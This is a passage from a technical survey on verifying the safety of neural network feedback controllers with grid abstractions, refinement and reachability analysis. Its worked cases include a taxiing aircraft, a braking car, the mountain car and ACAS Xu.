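which settles at D = h/(κδ). A controller that corrects quickly can absorb a good deal of error. Smaller cells help in proportion to their width. Shorter steps make matters worse, because the controller has less time to correct between one replacement and the next.

One-step error from separate bounds accumulates to a limit that does not depend on δ. The heading changes by the turning rate times δ, so uncertainty about the command adds an excess of cδ per step, where c is a constant. Adding cδ instead of h at each step gives a limit of c/κ. Multi-step error therefore dominates when steps are very short.

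### Why faster control is harder to verify

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues ran the taxiing analysis at four control frequencies, with the same network and number of cells. The area they could verify shrank as the frequency rose, even though engineers usually expect a controller that updates more often to perform better. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the cell sizes and the steering formula, assuming perfect estimates.

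| Control frequency | Cells verified to stay on the runway | False sideways speed | Distance from the centreline within which a path can keep its heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% | 0.17 m/s | 0.6 m |
| 2 Hz | 89% | 0.34 m/s | 1.3 m |
| 10 Hz | 76% | 1.7 m/s | 6.3 m |
| 100 Hz | 0% | 17 m/s | the whole runway |

A path in the abstraction can drift outwards by a whole cell at every step, however short the step is, so the false speed is the width of a cell divided by the duration of a step. In the cells with headings between 0° and 0.47°, the aircraft drifts outwards at no more than 0.04 m/s, but a path can move 0.17 m per step. At 100 Hz, that is 17 m/s, more than three times the aircraft's total speed.

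The real controller would turn the aircraft back, but the graph can fail to capture that turn too. If the heading changes by less than a bin's width in one step, a path can stay in the same heading bin, as if the aircraft had not turned. At 10 m from the centreline and nearly parallel to it, the aircraft turns back at about 7.4° per second. At 1 Hz, that is 7.4° per step, or almost 16 bins, so every path has to turn too. At 10 Hz, it is 0.74° per step, which still forces a path into another bin, but within 6.3 m of the centreline the turn is too small to do so. At 100 Hz, the turn at 10 m is only 0.074° per step, so a path can stay in the same bin.

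This explains the drop to exactly 0%. The steering formula never turns the aircraft faster than about 22° per second anywhere on the grid. At 100 Hz that is 0.22° per step, which is less than half a bin. A path from any cell can therefore hold its heading and move sideways by one cell per step until it leaves the runway. Starting at the centreline, this takes 58 steps, or 0.58 s, whereas the real aircraft would need at least 2 s to cover 10 m in any direction.

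In these runs, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues took the range of possible commands from error bounds that they had estimated by sampling the network. The percentages in the table therefore show how the method behaves as the frequency rises, but they do not prove the network safe at any of the four frequencies.

### A model of continuous control

In the approach so far, each graph step corresponds to one command. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues let the network adjust the steering continuously, so they can choose the length of a graph step freely.

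Standard tools for continuous motion work with differential equations and cannot take a large network as part of them. The method therefore replaces the network, separately for each cell, with a linear formula plus an error term:

φ = a·x + b + e, with e between e₁ and e₂.

Here x is the state, a and b are fitted constants, and e₁ and e₂ bound the difference between the network and the formula. The aircraft may leave its starting cell during the step, so the formula has to hold over a larger region. This creates a circular problem, because the size of the region depends on where the aircraft can go, and computing that requires the formula. The method breaks the circle by guessing and checking:

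1. Simulate the motion from random states in the cell, draw a region around the start and end points, and enlarge it by some percentage.
2. Fit the linear formula to the network's outputs in this region, and take the largest differences in either direction as e₁ and e₂.
3. Use CORA, a reachability tool, to enclose all states that the aircraft can reach during and at the end of the step.
4. If the enclosure leaves the region at any moment, enlarge the region and repeat from step 2.

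The edges lead to the cells that the enclosure touches at the end of the step. With this graph, 84% of the cells count as safe, more than at 10 Hz, and the forward search again settles on a small region around the centreline.

The argument has a gap in step 2. The bounds e₁ and e₂ come from samples, and between the samples the network may differ from the formula by more. To close the gap, a verifier has to show for every cell that

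a·x + b + e₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ a·x + b + e₂

throughout the region and for every generated image. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum. For around 80% of the cells, neither could prove or refute the bounds. Most queries to alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time even with a limit of 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors.

Most of the settled queries confirmed the bounds, but in a few cells the network exceeded them by around 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all the bounds by 10% and repeated the analysis, and the share of safe cells fell from 84% to 83%. The wider bounds allow for violations of the size they had found, but larger ones may exist in the cells that the verifiers could not settle. A cell is proved safe only if the bounds hold in every cell that its paths visit, so one unsettled cell can undermine the result for many others.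 Both percentages therefore depend on bounds that have not been verified in every cell, and the proof is incomplete.

Part of the difficulty was that the verifiers accepted only limits on the output alone, whereas these limits depend on the input. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore had to add connections that carry the input through to the output. They also planned to submit the queries to the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and the queries have since become a benchmark there called LinearizeNN. The benchmark appears in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

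The 2026 competition also introduced a new input format, partly because the old one could not express linear constraints of this kind. Good results on the benchmark would still not finish the taxiing proof, because the competition can realistically test only a sample of the 16,384 cells. Its rules allow at most six hours for all queries in a benchmark, which would leave 1.3 s per cell.

A completed proof would still apply to an idealised controller that updates continuously, whereas real controllers update at intervals. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that these intervals also fluctuate slightly. Widening e₁ and e₂ to allow for the aircraft's movement between updates, which is at most 5 cm at 100 Hz, would probably be enough to cover a fast controller.

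### Composing the network and the plant

Cai and colleagues keep the fixed control period and reduce the two errors directly. They reduce one-step error by composing the network and the plant into a single function and bounding the next state as a whole. This preserves the link between each state and its command.

The simpler of the two methods they tried adds the plant's equations to the network as a final layer and passes everything to alpha-beta-CROWN. It failed on the taxiing problem because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90°, where the tangent has no finite limit.

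The other way uses nnenum to compute the network's output exactly. The program divides the cell into pieces on which the network is affine and stores each piece as a star set. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its coefficients can also be constrained by linear inequalities, and it records which inputs produce which outputs. The program then applies a linear approximation of the plant to each star set and adds a bound on the approximation error. Finally, it tests which cells the resulting sets intersect, without drawing a box around them. This approach requires a ReLU network of moderate size.

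### Unrolling several steps

Composition does not remove multi-step error, because the program still replaces each result with whole cells. Cai and colleagues do this less often by unrolling the loop. They join m copies of the network and the plant, compute where the aircraft can be after m steps, and only then replace the result with whole cells, so the path can jump within a cell only once every m steps.

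An unrolled graph could miss a trajectory that leaves the runway and returns between two checked steps. The method therefore also computes the cells reachable after 1, 2, …, m − 1 steps and checks whether any are unsafe.

Unrolling also changes what a closed set means. With m = 2, a closed set K in the two-step graph guarantees that an aircraft in K is in K again two steps later, but it may leave K in between, so K need not be invariant. K and all states reachable from it in one step together form an invariant set, and the check of the intermediate step also covers the states outside K.

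The table compares the methods on the taxiing aircraft. The first two columns of results are for searches that start from one test cell. The final set is the set the forward search settles on when it starts from headings of up to 10° anywhere on the runway. The times are for the whole grid, summed over several machines.

| Method | Cells after 1 step | Cells after 2 steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
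|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds (baseline) | 18 | 55 | 661 | – |
| Composed, 1 step at a time | 13 | 40 | 383 | 51 h |
| Composed, 2 steps at a time | 13 | 25 | 240 | 3,955 h |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. Composition reduces the set from 661 to 383 cells, and unrolling accounts for the rest of the difference. The searches settled after 22 s for the baseline and the one-step method and after 26 s for the two-step method.

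On the original problem, the baseline also proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from these starting states, so Cai and colleagues made the problem harder in two ways. They first doubled the width and height of the cells and started from distances of up to 9 m. The baseline and the one-step method then failed at 3 s, and only the two-step method proved safety. Next, they used a less-trained controller, which corrects more slowly. The baseline failed at 15 s, but both composed methods proved safety.

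Unrolling two steps, where Cai and colleagues stopped, raises the time per cell from about 11 seconds to more than 14 minutes, or 77-fold. The second copy of the network adds neurons, and the generator needs two more inputs for the second image. Both slow exact analysis, because the number of affine pieces can multiply with each copy.

### A braking car that never stops in the graph

The second case is a car that must brake in time to avoid a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed, from 0 to 30 m/s. Each variable has 100 bins, so a cell is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A network estimates the distance from a generated 32 × 32 camera image, and a second network chooses the braking force, 20 times per second. The plant is linear, so the simpler form of composition works, and alpha-beta-CROWN can handle the convolutional layers.

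Working one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, not even one where the car was 60 m away and almost at a standstill. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the car slows by at least 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so at 0.3 m/s it rolls less than 3 cm before it stops.

The cause is again the false speed. In 0.05 s, the car slows by less than 0.3 m/s unless it brakes harder than 6 m/s², so a path can stay in the lowest speed bin. The car is still moving in some of that bin's states, so the path can also enter the next distance bin. It advances 0.6 m every 0.05 s, a speed of 12 m/s, until it hits the obstacle.

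Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and three steps 2,669. Cai and colleagues also lowered the control frequency to 10 and 5 Hz. Real performance suffered a little: the number of cells in which simulations found a collision rose from 3,463 to 3,521 and 3,617. But the number of cells they could prove safe rose far more. In the table, the results are in order of the time that one graph step covers. (An appendix to the paper interchanges the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, while the main text has them right.)

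| Time covered by one graph step | Control frequency | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

Rows that cover the same time give almost the same results, although one comes from unrolling and the other from a slower controller. In this example, the number of undecided cells depends mainly on how often the program returns to whole cells, and hardly on the controller's behaviour. At 20 Hz, 39% of the cells remain undecided even after unrolling three steps, compared with 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz.

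Slowing a controller down to make its safety provable is questionable, since the real car becomes slightly less safe. Unrolling avoids that problem. It also increased computing time less here than for the aircraft, probably because bound propagation does not have to list every affine piece. At 10 Hz, one step took 125 GPU-hours and three took 374. A version with a transformer, a more complex type of network, proved nearly the same numbers of cells safe at 10 Hz but took 2,631 hours for one step and 3,609 for three. Cai and colleagues report that unrolling beyond three steps was impractical.

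In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled all the undecided cells at 20 Hz, using the same generated images. They found collisions from 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe, in 1,043 GPU-hours. Their method uses the grid only for the starting states, then carries the computed sets forward without returning to whole cells. It also works backwards from the collision. These two analyses, with some splitting of the starting cells, decided all but three of the safe cells, and unrolling decided those three. Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why unrolling contributed so little, but one likely reason is that its main benefit in the earlier study was to avoid whole cells, which their method already does.

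Without a graph, the braking proof covers only a fixed number of steps, in this case 238, or 11.9 s. That is enough for this problem, because a car that starts at no more than 30 m/s and decelerates by at least 2.53 m/s² stops within that time. The taxiing aircraft has no such stopping point, so its proof still needs an invariant set. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds for the braking problem account for all floating-point error.

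## Refining the cells

After a failed proof, refinement uses the failed search to decide where smaller cells, or tighter bounds on their successors, might help. If every cell were halved instead, most of the new cells would make no difference.

### The refinement loop

Model checkers use a standard procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR):

1. Search the graph for a path from an initial cell to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the system is safe for all time.
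2. Test whether a real trajectory follows the path into an unsafe state. If one does, report a violation.
3. Otherwise, split cells to break the path, recompute the affected edges and return to step 1.

For step 2, let the path be c₀ → c₁ → … → cₙ. Let X₀ be the initial states in c₀, and let Xₜ₊₁ be the part of F(Xₜ) that lies in cₜ₊₁. If some Xₜ is empty, no trajectory follows the path. A program can usually compute only over-approximations of these sets. If one of them is empty, the path is spurious, but if none is, the path may still be spurious, and the program has to search for a violation by simulation. Any simulated trajectory from I that enters U is a violation, whether or not it follows the path.

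Take the map F(x) = x² again, with x ≥ 2 unsafe, and let the initial states be −0.9 ≤ x < 0. The search finds the path

[−0.9, 0) → [0, 2) → [2, 4).

The states that arrive in the middle cell are at most 0.81, while those that leave it for the unsafe cell are at least √2 ≈ 1.41. A split anywhere between these values breaks the path. If the program splits halfway, at 1.11, some states in [0, 1.11] still move into (1.11, 2), so the search finds a longer path. Only states above √1.11 ≈ 1.05 make that move, so the program next splits halfway between 0.81 and 1.05, at 0.93. The cell [0, 0.93] maps into itself, and the proof succeeds.

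If −1 is also an initial state, the same rule splits at 1.21, 1.05, 1.01, 1.003 and so on, and never finishes. The trajectory from −1 lands on 1 and stays there, but every state above 1 eventually passes 2. Any split above 1, however close, leaves states in the lower cell that escape. Splitting exactly at 1, the largest state that arrives, would have worked immediately.

The program can reuse much of its earlier work. If a cell had no edge to d, its pieces have none either, and a command that the verifier ruled out for the whole cell can't occur in a piece. Splitting never loses a certified cell, provided the computed image of each piece lies inside that of the whole cell.

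### Which cells to split

In the earlier example, the plant has next state 1.2x + u and the closed-loop map is 0.9x. With four cells of width 1, the computed images are too wide, and the search finds the path [0, 1] → [1, 2] → outside.

One rule is to split the last cell that a real trajectory can reach along the false path. Here that cell is [0, 1], because no state in it moves above 0.9. Halving it isn't enough, since the computed image of [0.5, 1] still extends to 1.05. When [0.5, 1] is halved as well, the computed image of [0.75, 1] ends at 0.975. The same splits on the negative side bring the total to eight cells, and the loop is then provably safe from every state between −1 and 1. The cells [1, 2] and [−2, −1] remain undecided.

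Another rule is to split cells at the boundary of the certified set. The cell [1, 2] has an edge to the outside cell, so the program halves it and its mirror image. The computed image of [1.5, 2] ends at 1.95, and all six cells now form a closed set. The proof covers every state from −2 to 2 with two fewer cells. This rule does better here because it splits the cell next to the unsafe region. In a larger problem, it may needlessly split cells along parts of the boundary that the system never approaches from its initial states.

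A program can also split every cell that has an edge to itself, but this helps only when the program has to prove that the system reaches a goal. In this example the splitting would never stop, because 0 is a fixed point.

Tabbara and colleagues split the cells that their analysis can't classify. Their method searches for suitable controls rather than checking a given network. For each cell, it computes a lower and an upper bound on a value that is positive exactly where some control sequence reaches the target safely. A positive lower bound certifies the cell. If the upper bound is zero or negative, no control sequence works from anywhere in the cell, so splitting it wouldn't help. The method can compute the upper bound only if the controls come from a finite list.

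A similar shortcut works when the network is fixed. The program does not need to split a cell if every state in it is in the unsafe set or will reach it. This is true if the whole cell lies inside the unsafe set, or if all its successors are already known to meet the same condition. A single path from the cell to the unsafe set is not enough to show this.

### The mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer used the self-loop rule for the mountain car. The state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step,

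p′ = p + v and v′ = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos 3p,

where the command u is −1, 0 or 1 and the disturbance δ lies between −w and w. The goal is at p = 0.6. The network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Julian and Kochenderfer trained it to reproduce a table of scores for the three commands, and it agrees with the table's best command 97.8% of the time.

The proof must show that the car cannot stay forever in any cell outside the goal. A cell has no self-loop if the car always moves farther in one step than the cell is wide, or if its velocity always changes by more than the cell's height. A slow car hardly changes position, so the program has to rely on the change in velocity. At p = 0.4, a push to the right adds only 0.0015 − 0.0025 cos 1.2 ≈ 0.0006 to the velocity per step. A cell there that includes v = 0 must therefore be less than about 0.0006 high, which is less than 1/200 of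 the velocity range.

The final grid has 341,523 cells and is uniform in most places. The small cells lie at low speeds, near p = −0.45 at the bottom of the valley, and on the slope near p = 0.4.

The table compares the three ways Julian and Kochenderfer looked for the commands that the network can issue in each cell. It gives the total number of commands over all cells.

| Method | Commands found | Time on one processor |
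|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 s |
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 s |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 s |

ReluVal's total is the correct one. Every cell has at least one command, so at most 2,604 cells (0.8%) have more than one. Uncertainty about the command therefore affects few cells in this problem.

Splitting can't remove a self-loop if a real state in the cell stays where it is. A car at rest would stay at p ≈ ±0.31 if the network pushed right, at ±0.52 if it did not push, and at −0.74 if it pushed left. The proof of arrival succeeds without a disturbance, so the network never outputs the action that would keep a car at rest at any of these positions.

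A disturbance enlarges these problem areas. With w = 0.25, it can hold a car at rest anywhere between p ≈ 0.24 and 0.37 while the network pushes right, so the network must not push right from rest in that range. At p = 0.4, the same disturbance can cut the gain in velocity from 0.0006 to 0.0002 per step, so the cells there may have to be much smaller.

The largest disturbance that the car can withstand may lie anywhere between w = 0.25, where the proof stops, and w = 0.5, where the worst-case simulations begin to fail. Smaller cells might extend the proof to larger disturbances, but the simulations may also overestimate the limit. They used only one pattern of disturbance, which always opposed the engine at full strength, and another pattern might stop the car at a smaller w.

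### Predicates in place of a finer grid

Predicate abstraction allows more general cuts than a grid, which divides the state space at fixed values of single variables. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as x ≥ 5 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same cell when every predicate has the same truth value in both. Ten predicates can define up to 1,024 cells, although many combinations of truth values may be impossible or unreachable. Adding a predicate refines the abstraction by splitting every cell in which that predicate is true in some states and false in others.

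*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this to ReLU networks that choose actions in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or solving a sliding-tile puzzle. The state variables are bounded integers, and an action may have several possible outcomes. The graph has an edge from c to d if, in some state of c, the network chooses an action that can lead to d. Checking whether an edge exists involves only one copy of the network.

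Solvers specialised in neural networks work with real numbers, not integers. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first let the variables take any real value. If the solver finds no solution, there is no edge. If it finds one with a fractional value, such as 2.5 blocks on the table, the program runs the solver again, once with at most 2 blocks and once with at least 3. Without such shortcuts, the analysis rarely finished.

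The predicates were chosen by hand, and their number mattered a great deal. Too few predicates left the cells large and the network queries slow, while too many made the number of cells explode. In the problems with six and eight blocks, the analysis was fastest when the predicates captured everything except the costs of moves, and these predicates were enough to prove the networks safe. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the analysis certified 4,839 of 4,900 initial cells. On a small racetrack problem, it proved nothing until every state had its own cell, and simply enumerating the states of that problem took less than a second.

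Enumeration exceeded its 4 GB memory limit on all the other problems. Vinzent and colleagues also tried bounded model checking, which uses one copy of the network per step, but it never got beyond seven steps on these problems within 12 hours.

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, published the following year, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates. Their program starts with no predicates and tests each path to an unsafe state in two stages.

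The program first ignores the network and checks whether any sequence of states could follow the path's actions from an initial state to an unsafe one. If none could, some condition along the path can't hold, and the program adds predicates that track this condition backwards. For example, if the path fails because x ≥ 5 must hold after an action that adds 2 to x, the program adds both x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 3.

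If such a sequence exists, the program runs the network on its states. If the network chooses the path's action every time, the violation is real. Otherwise, it chooses a different action in some state s. The edge is in the graph because the network chooses the path's action in another state of the same cell, called the witness. The program adds predicates that separate s from the witness, and tracks these backwards too. Vinzent and colleagues call this witness splitting. They also tried separating s from every other state.

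The program tests only one sequence of states per path, so it may treat a path as spurious even though another sequence would follow it to an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure still reaches a correct answer, because every refinement separates at least two states that shared a cell and there are only finitely many states. This guarantee does not extend to continuous state spaces.

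The experiments covered 27 networks with two hidden layers, each with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Witness splitting proved 14 networks safe and found violations in six. The table shows some of the proofs, all of which hold for unlimited time.

| Problem | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Predicates | Rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, network ignores costs | 16 | 9 s | 19 | 10 |
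| 4 blocks, network ignores costs | 64 | 82 s | 20 | 10 |
| 4 blocks, network considers costs | 64 | 25,082 s | 29 | 10 |
| 8 blocks, network ignores costs | 16 | 29,156 s | 64 | 32 |
| Sliding tiles, network ignores costs | 64 | 42,286 s | 128 | 66 |

Separating s from every other state was often faster on easy problems but settled only 17 networks. The order of the search mattered more. The program first explores the cells that differ from the unsafe condition in the fewest predicates, and it settled seven fewer networks without this ordering.

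For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. Its algorithms found all six violations, three of them faster than witness splitting, but proved no network safe. The violations were at most four steps long, which suits a search that works one step at a time.

Separating two states captures the network's behaviour only crudely, because the states may differ in variables that don't affect its decision. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, used a solver to find the variables that do affect it and built predicates only from those. This sometimes helped, but no version of the method was best overall. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to networks restricted to the actions possible in the current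 state.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state over unlimited time when actions have random outcomes. Each action has finitely many possible outcomes, whereas the LiDAR robot's Gaussian noise allows infinitely many. A counterexample here is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted risk. Even if every path is real, the paths may need different starting states within the same initial cell, so that no single starting state has the total risk. The program then has to split that cell.

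### When refinement must succeed

Finer cells are certain to work if the system is safe with some room to spare. Measure distances by the largest difference in any variable, and let h be the longest side of any cell. Let S be a set of states within the divided region that contains all the initial states and lies more than h from the unsafe set. Three constants describe the problem:

- S has margin e if, for every x in S, all states within distance e of F(x) also lie in S.
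- F has Lipschitz constant L if ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.
- The one-step error is at most kh if every state in the computed image of a cell lies within kh of the true image.

**Theorem.** If (L + k)h ≤ e, the cells that meet S form a closed set that contains no unsafe cells, so the loop is safe for all time.

**Proof.** Let c be a cell that meets S, and let y be a state in both. Take any state z in the computed image of c. Some x in c satisfies ‖z − F(x)‖ ≤ kh. Since x and y lie in the same cell, ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ Lh. Hence z is within (L + k)h ≤ e of F(y), and so z lies in S. Every cell that the computed image touches contains such a z and therefore meets S. The outside cell contains no state of S, so no edge leads there. This proves that the cells meeting S form a closed set. None of them contains an unsafe state, because all their states are within h of S. ∎

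The refinement can be run without knowing S, e or L, and it works if such a set exists. If a disturbance of up to e can shift the state at every step, the states reachable from I form a set with margin e. So refinement works if the system would stay within the region, and a little away from danger, even under small disturbances.

In the example with closed-loop map 0.9x, let S be the interval from −1.8 to 1.8. Then e = 0.18, L = 0.9 and k = 0.3, so cells of width 0.15 suffice. They are smaller than necessary because the theorem allows for cells that extend beyond S. If S is a union of cells, the term with L disappears and the condition becomes kh ≤ e. For the interval from −2 to 2, where e = 0.2, this limits the cell width to 2/3, as found earlier.

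The theorem also guarantees that some kinds of local refinement succeed. The proof requires only the cell c itself to be small, so a sufficiently small cell that meets S leads only to other cells that meet S. Any path to danger must therefore pass through a cell that is still too large. If the program always halves the largest cell on the path along its longest side, each round splits a cell above a fixed size. This can happen only finitely often in a bounded region, so the refinement eventually stops. The rule that split at 1.11 and then at 0.93 has no such guarantee, although it succeeded in that example.

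If a network chooses from a list of commands, F jumps wherever the choice changes, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The argument still works if S has margin e under every command that the network issues within distance h of a state, not just the one it issues there. L is then the Lipschitz constant of the plant for a fixed command. This condition is stricter because both commands have to keep the system in S near a boundary between them.

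Researchers in symbolic control call a similar guarantee robust completeness. It means that if some controller could meet the requirement even under slightly larger disturbances, synthesis on a fine enough abstraction will find a controller that meets it. Yinan Li and Jun Liu built the synthesis tool ROCS on this idea. According to Tabbara and colleagues, its underlying methods establish robust completeness under assumptions about the system's regularity, the state labelling and the grid resolution.

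### A safe system that defeats every box grid

Without a margin, refinement can fail however small the cells are. For example, let F rotate the plane by 45° about the origin. Every trajectory stays at a constant distance from the origin, so every disc centred there is invariant. But on a square grid with a corner at the origin, every cell has a path to the outside, even if the program computes every image exactly.

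Tracking the corner of a cell that is farthest from the origin shows this. The rotation carries that corner into some cell, and the next step can start from that cell's farthest corner. With cells of width 1, one such path begins as follows.

| Step | Farthest corner of the cell | Distance from the origin | The corner moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 1.41) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (−0.71, 2.12) |
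| 2 | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | (−2.83, 1.41) |
| 3 | (−3, 2) | 3.61 | (−3.54, −0.71) |
| 4 | (−4, −1) | 4.12 | (−2.12, −3.54) |
| 5 | (−3, −4) | 5.00 | (0.71, −4.95) |

The distance from the origin to the cell's farthest corner grows at every step. A farthest corner has coordinates ih and jh, where i and j are non-zero whole numbers. After the rotation, the coordinates are (i − j)h/√2 and (i + j)h/√2. At least one of these is non-zero, and a non-zero coordinate can't lie on a grid line because √2 is irrational. The rotated corner is therefore closer to the origin than the farthest corner of the cell it lands in. The squared distance of a grid corner is a whole multiple of h², so it rises by at least h² per step and eventually exceeds any limit. Smaller cells only increase the number of steps this takes.

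Every edge on this path is real, so the failure comes entirely from multi-step error. Boxes of unequal size don't help either. A rotation preserves area, so if it maps a finite union of boxes into itself, it must map the union exactly onto itself. But the union has only horizontal and vertical sides, which the rotation makes diagonal. The same area argument shows that no bounded set has a positive margin.

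Using rings around the origin as cells solves the problem at once. A rotation preserves distance from the origin, so each ring leads only to itself if it includes its inner edge but not its outer one. The program must use this property of rotations, because if it computes the new distance numerically and rounds upper bounds up, the computed image of each ring overlaps the next ring.

The proof with rings is correct but would be of little use for a real machine, because if the distance grew by just 0.01% per step, every trajectory except the one at the origin would eventually leave any disc. If the distance shrinks slightly, squares work too. Suppose each step also reduces the distance by 1%, which gives a disc of radius 10 a margin of 0.1. The theorem also holds for straight-line distance, with h as the diagonal of a cell. With exact images, L = 0.99 and k = 0, so the diagonal can be up to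 0.101, which gives about 78,000 squares. With a reduction of 0.1% per step, the margin is a tenth as large and the number of squares is about a hundred times larger.

### Why no method settles every case

A better choice of cells can handle the rotation, but no refinement rule can determine safety for every system. Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, so no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every such system, whether it can reach an unsafe state.

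Neural feedback loops can be just as general. If the plant's next state is the network's output, F = N, and a ReLU network can compute any continuous map made of finitely many linear pieces. Such maps can carry out any computer program step by step, with the program's memory stored in the digits of the state variables. If the unsafe set represents the program stopping, deciding safety means deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

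This construction relies on storing unlimited information in exact digits, which a small disturbance would destroy. Fine enough cells will still prove safety for systems that are safe with a margin. Simulation can also detect many unsafe systems. If a whole patch of initial states leads into the unsafe set, simulations from ever more closely spaced initial states will eventually find a violation. Refinement may run forever on a system that is safe but has no margin, and a program can't in general tell such a system from one that needs smaller cells. In practice, refinement needs a limit on time or on the number of cells, and the program must report "unknown" when it reaches that limit.

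## Controllers designed to fit the cells

Refinement adapts the cells to a given controller. A designer who can still change the controller can instead adapt it to the cells by making it issue a single command throughout each cell. A program then finds each cell's command by running the network once, without a verifier. The network can have any size and any type of layer.

### One command per cell

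The simplest way to get such a controller is to round the state before the network reads it. Let r(x) be the centre of the cell that contains x. The modified loop has the closed-loop map

F(x) = f(x, N(r(x))).

Within a cell, the command is a constant u, so the program only has to enclose f(x, u) over the cell. It can no longer pair a state with a command meant for another state, which removes the part of the one-step error that came from the network. The excess from enclosing the plant and the multi-step error both remain.

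When a plant's next state is 1.2x + u and the network computes u = −0.3x, bounding the network and the plant separately proves that x stays between −2 and 2 only if the cells are no wider than 2/3. If the network instead receives only the centre of the cell containing x, a width of 1 is enough.

| Cell | Command | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | −0.45 | [0.75, 1.95) |
| [0, 1) | −0.15 | [−0.15, 1.05) |

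The negative side mirrors these values, so the four cells form a closed set.

This proof covers the rounded controller, which behaves differently from the original. Every trajectory in the original loop shrinks towards 0, but in the rounded loop a trajectory that starts at 0.9 goes through 0.93, 0.966 and 1.009, drops back to 0.76, and stays between 0.75 and 1.05 forever. The guarantee therefore applies only if the machine runs the rounded controller, and the designer has to check that that controller still does its job.

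Sensor errors weaken the method because a slightly wrong reading near the boundary of a cell can fall in the neighbouring cell. The program therefore has to allow for the commands of every cell in which the reading could fall.

### Rounding the state in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied rounding to a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly at 1.5° per second or strongly at 3° per second, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers first stored the advisories in a large table, which an early prototype compressed about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. The prototype has one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

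The analysis generously assumes that the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the system's own aircraft keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once. It checks once per second for a collision, which means that the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range.

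Bak and Tran round five quantities: the differences between the two aircraft's positions along two axes, the heading of the system's own aircraft, and the two speeds. They don't need to round the intruder's heading, because they can always rotate the map so that the intruder flies east. The program converts the rounded values to the distance and angles that the networks take as input.

While an aircraft turns at a constant rate, its position and the components of its velocity obey linear equations. A fixed matrix therefore takes the state at one second to the state at the next, and the inverse matrix takes it back. This lets the program compute the predecessors of a polytope exactly and search backward from the collisions:

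1. Divide the collision states into small polytopes by position, heading and speed. Pair each one with every advisory that the system could have issued last.
2. Apply the inverse matrix for that advisory. The result is a polytope P that contains all the states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks once in each rounding cell that P touches, and keep the cells where they issue the required advisory.
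4. If one of these cells lies entirely outside the system's range, report a path from a starting state to a collision.
5. If the networks issue the required advisory in every cell, keep P whole. Otherwise, cut P along the cell boundaries and keep the matching parts. Return to step 2 with whatever is left.

The backward search on a transition graph continues from whole cells at every step. Here the cells only determine the advisories, while the polytopes keep their exact shape, so there is no multi-step error. The polytopes at the start are slightly too large because their straight edges enclose a curved range of velocities.

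If every branch of the search ends without reaching a starting state, no encounter that starts outside the system's range leads to a collision at any of the one-second checks, however long it lasts. With exact polytopes, however, there is no longer a finite graph to guarantee that the search ends. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a backward path could in theory continue forever without meeting a starting state, though they never observed this.

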